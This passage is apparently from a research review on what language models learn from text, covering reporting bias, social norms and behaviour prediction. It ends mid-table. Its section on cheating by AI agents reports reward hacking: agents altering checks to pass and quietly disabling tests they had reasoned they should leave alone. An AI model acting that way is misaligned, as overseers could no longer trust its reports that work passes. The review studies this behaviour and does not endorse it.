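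That is a small gain from one sentence, but the same knowledge helps with many others. A thousand objects and a hundred containers make 100,000 pairs, and people have never written about most of these pairs, so a network could not memorise an answer for each. If it learns a rough size for each of the 1,100 things, it can answer for every pair, including the tuba and the backpack. Real networks don't store a list of sizes, but training favours anything that serves the same purpose. *Language writ large* similarly suggests that some of the apparent depth of ChatGPT's answers comes from constraints built into human language, which show up when there is enough of it.

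Recovery should also fail where the calculation's assumptions don't hold. It assumes that the sentences are independent. If all writers exaggerate in the same direction, as they do when they mention green bananas more than yellow ones, their sentences repeat the same error instead of correcting it. The calculation also assumes that the ratio differs from 1. If a sentence is equally likely whether a fact is true or false, even a million such sentences won't change the odds. And training rewards whatever predicts well, so a network may rely on a simpler rule, such as that "tuba" tends to appear near "heavy".

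The linguist Lenci (2023) argues in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* that pretraining gives a model only what it can recover from the way words occur together. Lenci also argues that models are unlikely to gain certain key skills of interpretation and inference unless developers add structured knowledge. The first claim is true but less restrictive than it sounds, since a model can recover the size of a tuba that way. The second is hard to reconcile with the mathematics that models did in 2026.

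### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth learn a great deal about the visible world from talk. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that their concepts strongly resemble those of sighted people, even for objects and events usually learned about by sight. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review by researchers on abstract concepts, says that many know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that they can reason about the causes and effects of colour. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow, for no obvious reason. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found the same tendency, though weaker, in people who became blind early in life.

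Blind people tend to miss facts that others have little reason to mention. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. People often remark on the size of an elephant but have little reason to compare a bear with a cow. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured objects whose colour serves no purpose. People talk about why stop signs are red.

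In another experiment in *Haptic Compensation*, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when asked to sort them into groups. So they knew the colours but didn't treat them as relevant to the sorting.

The comparison with language models is loose. Blind people can touch things and ask someone what colour a shirt is, while a model has far more text than anyone could hear in a lifetime. But the human evidence shows that people can learn about colour without seeing it, and it gives two patterns to look for in models: weak knowledge of comparisons that people seldom make, and knowledge that goes unused.

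### Impossible events and unlikely ones

The cleanest test of recovery uses base models, because they haven't been trained on human ratings. For *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues wrote or collected 1,215 pairs of short sentences, one describing a plausible event and the other an implausible one. In many pairs, the two sentences used the same words and differed only in who did what to whom. The researchers compared models with people. A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability, and people got it right if they rated that sentence higher on average. The latest version of the study covers five models released between 2018 and 2023.

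| The contrast | Implausible sentence | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | The laptop bought the teacher | 93–98% | 100% |
| Likely or unlikely | The boy tutored the nanny | 74–84% | 95% |
| Typical or untypical object | The actor won the battle | 86–93% | 99% |
| Clear-cut roles (38 pairs only) | The criminal is arresting the cop | 79–89% | 100% |

Guessing would score 50%. The human score in the first row is perfect partly because the researchers dropped participants who did not rate the possible events clearly higher than the impossible ones. That doesn't affect the main comparison, between the first two rows. People scored 5 percentage points lower on unlikely events than on impossible ones, and the models scored 13 to 22 points lower.

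Reporting bias predicts this result. Writers hardly ever describe impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, so a model learns to give such sentences a low probability. They do describe unlikely events, because those are worth telling. A child scolding the principal is less likely than the reverse but more worth writing about, and three of the five models gave it the higher probability.

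Kauf and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation. In ordinary sentences, the subject of "buy" is normally a person or an organisation, so a model could learn to reject the laptop as a buyer from how people use the verb, without learning anything about laptops. No such rule excludes a sentence about a boy tutoring a nanny. Both explanations fit the data. To separate them, researchers would need to count how often each kind of event appears in the training text and check whether the models' errors follow the over-reported ones.

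The probability a model assigns to a sentence is also an imperfect measure of what it has learned about events, because it depends on wording as well as meaning. The researchers compared pairs of sentences with similar meanings, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". People's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.90, while the best models reached 0.56. A model may therefore have learned a fact about events that its probabilities obscure, because they also reflect how common the words are.

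These scores are now out of date. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, or internal numbers, and performance on unlikely events rose steadily with size among the models tested. The study still shows that a model can recover a good deal of unstated knowledge just by learning to predict words. It also suggests that how common things are is the hardest knowledge to recover.

### People are easier than pianos

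Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, designed a test that a model can't pass by favouring common words. Each item has two beginnings and two endings. In one, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right, and the piano is then either to Ali's right or to Ali's left. The two endings are equally plausible until the reader knows which way Ali turned. A model gets a full point for matching both endings to the right beginnings and half a point for matching one, so guessing scores 50% on average.

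The test has 4,374 items in 11 areas, from the properties of materials to relations between people. The best of 20 freely available models scored 80%, against 95% for people. Social interactions were the easiest area: the models averaged 86% on items such as whether someone who is being rude to another person is respecting or insulting them, and the best model reached 95%. Spatial relations were the hardest, with an average of 62% and a best score of 75%, while people scored 96%. (People made mistakes too. Many accepted that a bakery to the north of Chao would be to the south once Chao turned around.)

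This order doesn't fit well with the view that models learn facts from text but miss social life. Much writing is about what people do to each other, and words such as "rude" already contain a judgement about behaviour. The items are very simple, though, and a model could know that rudeness is insulting without knowing how to chase a late payment.

The piano is a different kind of problem because its position relative to Ali changes from one scene to the next. A model can't learn that position as a general fact, so it has to keep track of the scene. Models get little practice at this from text, since writers rarely state where things are, even in photo captions. The low score on spatial relations may therefore be due more to models rarely having needed this skill than to writers leaving out a fact.

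Changing only the names and objects in the test items moved some models' scores by as much as 7 points, though it should have made no difference. Some of the errors therefore came from unreliability rather than missing knowledge. A model that answers a question about left and right correctly for a piano but incorrectly for a sofa has learned the concept but applies it inconsistently.

The 80% score is out of date. On Humanity's First Exam, a test of questions that people find easy, published in November 2026, the best models answer nearly every question correctly on a single try.

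### Smell, touch and movement

If text permanently leaves anything out, it is probably what things feel like and how people move. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two large surveys. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how exciting a word is or how large a thing it refers to. Others covered how much people experience the thing through each sense, or by moving a particular part of the body. The researchers gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They had to reword some questions to ask about human experience, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

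Xu and colleagues compared how closely models agree with individual people to how closely people agree with each other. They found no sign that the models agreed less in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement.

Training on images seems to help. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had not. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that the correlation between model and human ratings of how visual a thing is rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. For movements of the foot and leg, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. In general, the more closely a quality was tied to sight, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and Gemini showed a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-4 was also better in other ways, so this comparison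 can't isolate the effect of images, but a general improvement would not obviously favour the visual questions.

The final paper appeared in 2025, but the ratings from OpenAI's models date from mid-2023. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models did worst on movement. People may write about their movements less often, or concepts of movement may depend on having a body. Only the second would support the strong claim that models cannot recover this knowledge from text.

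A later experiment suggests a third possibility, that models have learned more about the senses than their ratings show. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on human ratings of 2,358 English words. On an evaluation set of 1,572 words, the model's agreement with people about which words are close together and which are far apart rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised agreement in English to 0.58 and also improved the model's ratings of movement, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

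Wu and colleagues describe this as a reorganisation of the model's concepts. A simpler reading is that the model already contained much of the information and learned to express it on the survey's scale, since ratings of a few thousand words can teach little about the human senses. GPT-4o-mini's results before the extra training support this reading. Its ratings of how visual things are had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08). Lack of sight can't easily explain this, because the model accepts images as well as text, and GPT-4 had reached 0.76 on a similar question. The model also improved very little when the researchers trained it on questions and answers instead of ratings, which again suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the form of the task.

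### Knowledge that stays unused

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales covering qualities such as the senses, emotion and social content. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for agreement among people.

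In the other experiment, the researchers asked the models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the replies into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and word association. For each noun, they compared how often people and models drew on each category. The best correlation was only 0.37, against a human ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings and other inner states less often. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the best correlation was 0.33, against a ceiling of 0.91.

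Some of that gap may come from the set-up, because the first list of nouns was originally in German and the models worked with English translations. Post-training may also contribute, because an assistant trained to give tidy, informative answers might treat a request for associations as a request for a definition. A language model did most of the sorting, but the researchers repeated part of it by hand and the results barely changed.

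Even so, the difference between 0.76 and 0.37 is large. Like the blind participants who could name the colours of fruit but did not sort by them, the models can rate how strongly a word relates to emotion when asked, but otherwise draw on emotion much less than people do. A simple gap in the training text is a poor explanation, because a model can't give good ratings of something it never learned. People may seldom write down the feelings that a word brings to mind, leaving the model few examples of mentioning them unasked, but the experiment doesn't settle whether this is the cause. In practice, a tool that has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it may be no more useful than one that lacks it, though it is probably easier to fix.

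### What text cannot carry

The tuba calculation gives a way to sort kinds of knowledge. A model can in principle recover an unstated fact if people would have written something different had the fact been false.

General facts about objects and people affect much of what is written about them, even when nobody states those facts. If tubas were the size of flutes, thousands of sentences about them would be different. Models have recovered a great deal of this kind of knowledge, and their remaining errors on simple questions are weak evidence that text lacks the information.

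How often things happen is harder to recover from text. The direct evidence is skewed, and a model can correct it only where there are other clues, such as advice to wait until a banana is no longer green. Published text has few clues about what share of first drafts a manager sends back, for example, because hardly anyone mentions the drafts that were accepted. The evidence on how well models make such corrections is also the oldest in this area, so it is the least informative about current systems.

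Text can convey how sensory experiences relate to each other, such as red being closer to orange than to green, but not the experiences themselves. This limit may matter a great deal in philosophy and would matter for a robot that cooks, but it matters very little to someone preparing a budget.

A model can recover some of a group's shared judgement, which Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, from written arguments between members about what is acceptable. Lawyers and programmers routinely have these arguments in public, but a team that settles such questions in conversation leaves almost no text for a model to learn from.

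Facts local to one office fail the test. For example, an office's shared drive may have two client lists, with the one marked "final" out of date. Everything on the public internet would read the same if the other list were the old one, so the ratio is 1, and neither more text nor a larger model can change the odds. At most, a model can learn from public text that files marked "final" are often out of date. A new employee starts with no more than that, and learns which list is current by asking a colleague or opening an email in which someone complains about the wrong list.

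## Do AI systems know everyday social norms, and do they act on them?

Social norms are shared expectations about what behaviour is appropriate in a situation, and people seldom write them down. The strongest evidence against the idea that this makes models trained on text bad at norms comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paired 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as reading in church, crying on a bus and flirting at a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In 2025, the researchers asked language models to estimate the average American rating of every scenario, and averaged each model's answers over five attempts. They tested GPT-4.5 in the first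 study and three newer models in the second.

They then compared the participants' errors with the models'. Error was the average distance between the group averages and either a participant's own ratings or a model's estimates.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants with a larger error | The same, with the model's answers rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
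| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column matters because participants had to answer in whole numbers, while the models could use decimals. Rounding the models' estimates made little difference. The estimates also tracked the human averages. GPT-5's accounted for 91% of the variation in those averages between scenarios, and those of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the four, for 82%. The method comes from a 1974 study whose ratings may be in the training text, but the scenarios here include taking a selfie, which that study can't have covered.

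These results are strong evidence against the weak version of non-recovery, the claim that today's models have not recovered what text leaves out, at least for everyday American norms. The experiment can't establish Strimling and colleagues' further claim that the models learned these norms from text alone, because all four had also been through post-training, in which people rate answers partly on how appropriate they are.

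The models tended to make the same mistakes. Participants rated reading in church 6.4 on average, presumably because they thought of hymn books and scripture, while three of the four models rated it between 2.4 and 4.9. People rated mumbling at the cinema 4.0, and every model rated it below 2. Strimling and colleagues suggest that mumbling sounds rude in general but is the politest way to talk during a film. All four models also rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did (6.1 to 7.5, against 4.6). Films and novels often show couples kissing at the cinema but seldom show the perspective of the people sitting behind them, so this looks like the kind of distortion that reporting bias would produce.

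Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. A small part of this arises because the human averages are typically off by about 0.3 points, which affects every model's measured error in the same way. But a rough calculation suggests that this would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. Most of the correlation must come from something the models share, and similar training text is an obvious candidate.

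### Why it is easy to beat people at predicting their own average

The comparison with people is less impressive than the percentages make it look, because the models and the participants did different tasks. The models had to predict the average rating, while the participants rated what they personally found appropriate. A participant's rating therefore reflects personal taste as well as knowledge of the norm, and the scoring counts differences in taste as errors.

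Suppose Sara knows exactly what the average American thinks about four kinds of behaviour. She herself enjoys singing, has more sympathy than most for people who cry in public, and dislikes shouting and the smell of popcorn. The numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Average rating | Sara's own rating | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting in a lift | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Singing on a bus | 4 | 5 | 3.3 |
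| Crying in the park | 6 | 7 | 6.8 |
| Eating at the cinema | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Average error | | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The model is wrong about every scenario but still beats Sara, who would have made no errors if the researchers had asked her to predict the average. A model can beat nearly everyone in this way as long as its errors are smaller than the usual differences in taste. It also benefits from having learned from millions of writers whose individual quirks tend to cancel out, which has little to do with understanding.

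Strimling and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared standard to be, and only partly what they like. This is probably partly true, but two people can disagree about whether dogs belong in bars without either being wrong about what everyone else thinks. The researchers also suggest a fairer test, in which people and models would both predict the average rating.

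The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, calls the test rigged in favour of humans, because the right answers are defined as what humans typically say. But no participant holds the typical opinion on everything, so this definition favours the group rather than its individual members.

The objection weakens the claim that models know norms better than people do, but not the finding that they agree with the average rating. A predictor that gave every scenario the same rating would have no noise, but it would explain none of the variation. To explain 91% of it, a model must have learned a great deal about what Americans find acceptable and in which settings.

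### The same norms in 90 societies

Three researchers from the same team have since repeated the exercise across 90 societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which 25,422 people rated 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario.

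The models did much worse than in the American study, though the two studies used different scales and scenarios, so their percentages should be compared with caution. Averaged over the 90 societies, GPT-5 had a smaller error than 55% of respondents, and the other three models beat 46%, 58% and 82%. In the societies where they did worst, the models beat between 2% and 17% of respondents. They still had the averaging advantage, so if anything these figures overstate how well they did.

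Within a typical society, the models still ranked the scenarios well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. They were less accurate about how societies differ. On average, their answers differed between societies less than half as much as the survey responses did. When Eriksson and colleagues compared how acceptable different societies found a single scenario, the models' answers correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33.

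Both results can hold because societies mostly agree. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that people everywhere care about not harming others, keeping their dignity on formal occasions and behaving in ways that make sense in context. A model that learned one list of ratings and used it for every country would therefore rank scenarios quite well in each of them, without capturing any of the differences between them. The models do only slightly better than that.

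Their accuracy also varied by behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models had nearly the same order. The models did well mostly on behaviours that respondents thought someone might object to as vulgar, and this held after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed on each one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviours. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, for example, but hardly any say how people feel about reading a newspaper at the table. If they are right, the models are least accurate about the norms that people write about least explicitly, as the argument predicts. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 15 behaviours and nobody counted how often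 the training text discussed them.

Models might know more than their answers to English questions show, so the researchers repeated part of the test in local languages for 16 societies. The estimated differences between societies grew but were still smaller than those in the survey. A further test found that the larger estimates matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide the cleanest comparison because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two, in English or in Arabic.

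About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples did not represent whole nations. The makeup of the samples seems unlikely to explain the result, since GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it about students in particular.

The evidence is mixed on whether the models' errors reflect a Western bias, which might be expected because little of the web's text comes from people outside rich Western countries. The errors were smaller in more developed societies, but most of that pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. The bias was clearer when the prompt named no country. Three of the four models then gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave answers closest to its estimates for Australia. *Scientists tested AI’s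 moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study of moral values, rather than manners, in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

Even an accurate national average of social norms has limited use in an office. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found substantial disagreement about norms among people from the same country. Someone writing to a client in Riyadh needs to know what that client expects, which may differ from the national average.

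### Norms in scenes that nobody has described

A test item such as "mumbling at the cinema" gives a model two facts that a person in the cinema has to notice, that someone is mumbling and that a film is on. It also leaves out the irrelevant details of the scene. In real life, recognising that a norm applies is often the hard part, and tests made of short phrases don't measure it.

In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to include this step. They wrote 1,853 questions about 1,077 short videos filmed by people wearing cameras, asking what the wearer should do next. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Keeping away is safe but doesn't help, and wading straight in may leave both people stuck, so the best answer is to get to dry ground first. A model has to choose the right action from five options and then the right reason for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got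 both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%.

When the researchers examined the models' reasoning on 100 of these tasks, they attributed more than 70% of errors to poor judgement about norms and less than 25% to misperception. This may not contradict the American survey, because the models had only a rough view of each event. They saw one frame per second, tiled into a single image, and heard no sound. A model may describe the objects in such an image correctly and still misunderstand what is going on, and it is hard to say whether that is an error of norms or of sight. The researchers had also removed questions that a model could answer without the video.

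The answer key is also open to doubt. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed some of the questions to people, who often disagreed with the official answers, mainly because those answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. The researchers then built their own test from similar videos, in which models had to propose actions without a list of options and connect each one to visible facts and reasons. The 12 models tested often found plausible actions but were poor at finding the full range of reasonable ones and at giving the right reasons for each. People also found it hard to settle on one answer. When two annotators worked on the same clip, their agreement was 0.81 for the list of reasonable actions and 0.61 for the best one.

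*EgoGapBench* (2026) describes a more specific weakness. Researchers took 543 of the *EgoNormia* questions and added an answer option describing an action that someone performs in the video. Models often chose this option, and their accuracy fell. Adding an unrelated action did not have this effect. So part of the problem is that models confuse what is happening in a scene with what the camera wearer should do, a mistake they could make even if they knew every relevant norm.

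All of the *EgoNormia* scores come from models of early to mid 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. *NormAct* (2026) tested planning in simulated scenes, using models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each scene, the model has an ordinary goal that it can reach by either following or breaking a norm that the instructions don't mention. For example, it might use a crossing or walk straight across the road, or ask permission before doing something or do it without asking. The models reached the goal in 67.3% of cases but complied with the norm in only 26.4%.

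*NormAct* then tested why the models failed by having a separate program look at each scene and name the norms that might apply before the model made its plan. With these cues, the share of cases in which a model both reached its goal and kept to the norm rose from 24.2% to 46.7%. A cue can't teach a model what a pedestrian crossing is for, so much of the failure must have come from not recalling norms the models already knew. *NormAct* attributes the gap to this rather than to missing social knowledge, which is a reasonable reading of the improvement. But the models still failed in more than half the cases, and some of those may involve norms they don't know or plans they can't make.

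The assistant that sends a grieving client the standard payment reminder would fail in the same way. The argument about training text predicts that models will answer questions about norms poorly. The evidence from *NormAct* fits a different weakness, in which a model could answer a question about a norm but doesn't consider the norm unless asked.

### Norms without a stake in them

Some people think AI systems wouldn't reliably follow social norms however much they knew about them. In *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that chatbots loosely conform to norms but "are not bound by them". People are bound because others punish violations, sometimes openly and sometimes just by avoiding the offender. We learn in childhood to feel shame when someone catches us lying and disgust when someone says something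 offensive. A person can lose a friendship or a career over a single lapse, so even selfish people mostly behave. A chatbot has no reputation to lose and doesn't feel bad about lying, so Browning and LeCun see nothing in it that would stop it from producing a racist tirade if a prompt made one the likely continuation.

They were writing soon after Microsoft and Google released the Bing and Bard chatbots, and they knew that developers were already using human ratings to correct bad answers. They thought this would never be enough, because there are too many ways to say the wrong thing for programmers to predict them all.

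Browning and LeCun's account of why people obey norms is convincing, but a system without those motives need not disobey. A satnav can keep a driver out of a bus lane without fearing a fine. Post-training also has some of the effect that Browning and LeCun attribute to shame, since it makes a model less likely to repeat what raters disliked. It doesn't need a separate rule for every possible offence, because models generalise from examples. How well they generalise has to be tested by experiment and can't be inferred from the argument about reputation.

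Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose a rival theory that does not involve stakes in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They suggest that people behave rather like language models, deciding how to act by completing a pattern. The pattern is the answer to the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They define a behaviour as normative when it is encouraged by a widely shared habit of approving it or of disapproving of the alternative. Approval and disapproval include smiles, frowns and gossip as well as prison sentences.

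In this theory, a sanction works by conveying information. Suppose a new employee has a 60% chance of taking a phone call at her desk and a 40% chance of stepping outside. She then sees two colleagues exchange a look when someone else takes a call at his desk. If her chance of stepping outside rises to 80%, the look was a sanction, although nobody aimed it at her. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers generally learn norms this way, by watching what happens to other people.

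If the theory is right, a model could learn to behave appropriately without caring what anyone thinks of it, provided that its training contains enough of these reactions. Novels and advice columns contain many, but nobody records things like the look between colleagues. The theory also separates explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation. Text is likely to cover the implicit ones badly. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes knowing a norm from knowing how people will enforce it.

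The theory assumes that a model trained on enough of a culture's text is a good stand-in for that culture, so it can't count as evidence that language models have learned human norms. But it does point to a problem that more knowledge won't solve, which is that the answer to "What does a person such as I do?" depends on who "I" is. The web contains text written like a courteous assistant and text written like a troll, and a model that has learned both norms and their violations can continue either.

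Häggström makes the same distinction in simpler terms, between knowing norms and being inclined to follow them. Strimling and colleagues measured only knowledge of norms. Häggström quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI, who draws a comparison with the examinations of imperial China. Candidates for high office had to write convincing essays on Confucian ethics. The examinations selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, many of whom were not good people.

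### Cheating by AI agents

Cheating lets us compare knowledge with behaviour, because the norm against it surely appears in every model's training text. Agents still cheat. NIST, the American standards agency, searched the records of earlier tests for agents that had cheated, and people checked each case it reported.

NIST describes one form of cheating in which an AI system solves a task using information that the test's designers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation. A trainee who copied last year's marked answers from the shared drive would be doing the human equivalent.

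A gap in the written record is a poor explanation for this. Developers don't publish their training text in full, but they all draw heavily on the public web, where people have written a great deal condemning cheating. A model trained on that much of the web has very likely learned that cheating is wrong.

Post-training is a more likely cause, and it could work in either direction. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever its program passes automatic checks. The agent can earn the reward by fixing the program or by altering the checks. If the developer doesn't notice that the agent is altering the checks, training reinforces this behaviour, whatever the model has learned about honesty from books. If the developer detects and penalises the behaviour, training discourages it.

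A weaker model may also cheat because it can't do the task honestly, as students sometimes do. Some models may fail to recognise that a particular shortcut counts as cheating, much as the planners in *NormAct* overlooked norms they knew. And a model that seldom cheats in tests may have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble tests, which is Yudkowsky's worry about examinations. Researchers could show a model a record of its own run and ask whether it contained cheating. If the model could pick out its own violations, ignorance of the norm would be ruled out. Developers could also run the same tests before and after each stage of post-training to find out where the habit came from.

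Some evidence from ordinary use suggests that AI systems sometimes break norms they know. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* draws on 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. In a small minority of them, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. Agents also break company rules that they have been given in writing, and the absence of a rule from the training text can't explain those violations.

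Cheating is an unusually favourable case for this argument, because people discuss it so much and the norm against it is very explicit. A model's knowledge of that norm is little evidence that it knows subtler ones. Cheating is also fairly easy to detect, because a program can check whether an agent has altered a test. Tact is much harder to check, so a model that rarely cheats might still be tactless.

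## How accurately do AI systems predict what people do?

People often break norms they accept, so a model that correctly predicts what people approve of may still be wrong about what they do. Researchers test how well a model predicts behaviour by giving it the instructions that participants in an experiment received, sometimes with a description of one participant, and comparing its answers with the participants' answers.

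A model can match people's average answer, the spread of their answers, or the answer of a particular person. Suppose players in a sharing game receive money and decide what share to give a stranger. Half give nothing and half give 50%. The table compares three imaginary models of these players.

| The model's answer | Average gift | Spread (standard deviation) | Average error per person | People predicted exactly |
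|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25% | 25% | 0 points | 25 points | None |
| 0% or 50%, by coin toss | 25% | 25 points | 25 points | Half |
| Each person's own choice | 25% | 25 points | 0 points | All |

The model that always gives 25% matches the average but is wrong about every individual. The coin-tossing model also matches the spread, but it can't be used to identify the generous people. Both models have the same average error, so readers can't distinguish them in a study that reports only this figure.

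Two other scores are more informative. The first is the correlation across people, which shows whether a model predicts larger gifts for the people who give more. The coin-tossing model would score about zero. The second is the penalty from pretraining, applied to what people actually did. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 each to gifts of 0% and 50% has a penalty of 0.69 for every player, compared with 4.61 for a model that assigns 0.98 to a gift of 25% and 0.01 to each of the others.

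### Predictions that are too rational

In 2022, Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Tauman Kalai had language models play the participants in several well-known experiments. Some of the results resembled the human ones, but on general-knowledge questions that people mostly have to guess at, some models gave the exact answer far more often than a group of people would.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with choices between gambles. For example, a person might choose between $40 for certain and a coin toss for $100. The toss is worth $50 on average, so someone who always maximises expected value would take it, but many people prefer the $40. The researchers asked five models to predict people's choices, using a collection of 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering,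 its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of maximising expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be the cause, because editing removes mistakes in reasoning from books and news articles. They also found that people make the same error about each other. When GPT-4o and human participants inferred what someone wanted from what that person chose, their conclusions had a correlation of 0.97, and both were close to what one would infer by assuming the person chose rationally. So models may have learned from text how people think others decide, rather than how they actually decide. But all five models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that text was the cause. In one variation,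 the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, and its answers became less rational and closer to those of people, which suggests that it could predict people better than it did.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show some of the same pattern. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models choose between gambles almost as a rational agent would, while people are far less consistent about losses than about gains. In a large set of economic and financial experiments, Bini and Jin (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Both studies looked at the models' own choices. A model might choose rationally and still predict correctly that people won't, although Liu and colleagues got similar results whether they asked models to predict people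 or to simulate them.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews research on games between several players and finds that models are generally fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the solution that game theory prescribes. In one game, each player names a number, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of everyone else would all name the lowest number allowed. People usually name much higher numbers, while models choose numbers closer to the minimum.

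A model can make these errors and still predict which way an experiment will turn out. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used 11 models in place of the participants in nine laboratory experiments on how people manage business operations. The best models reproduced nearly all of the statistical findings but were worse at matching the distribution of people's answers. Such predictions may be good enough for a manager who only wants to know which of two policies will lead staff to order more stock. The paper attributes much of this success to post-training, but all 11 models had been post-trained, so there was no base model to compare them with.

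### Digital twins

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model given enough information about one person to answer new questions as that person would. Some early results were encouraging. Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin scores 0.85.

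*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the interview-based twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes. Twins that had only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, so most of the accuracy was available without the interview. The score for economic games, in which people make choices about money, was 0.66.

The most thorough test is less encouraging. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and asked the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article. Most of the twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the table,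 accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale counts as 0.83.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
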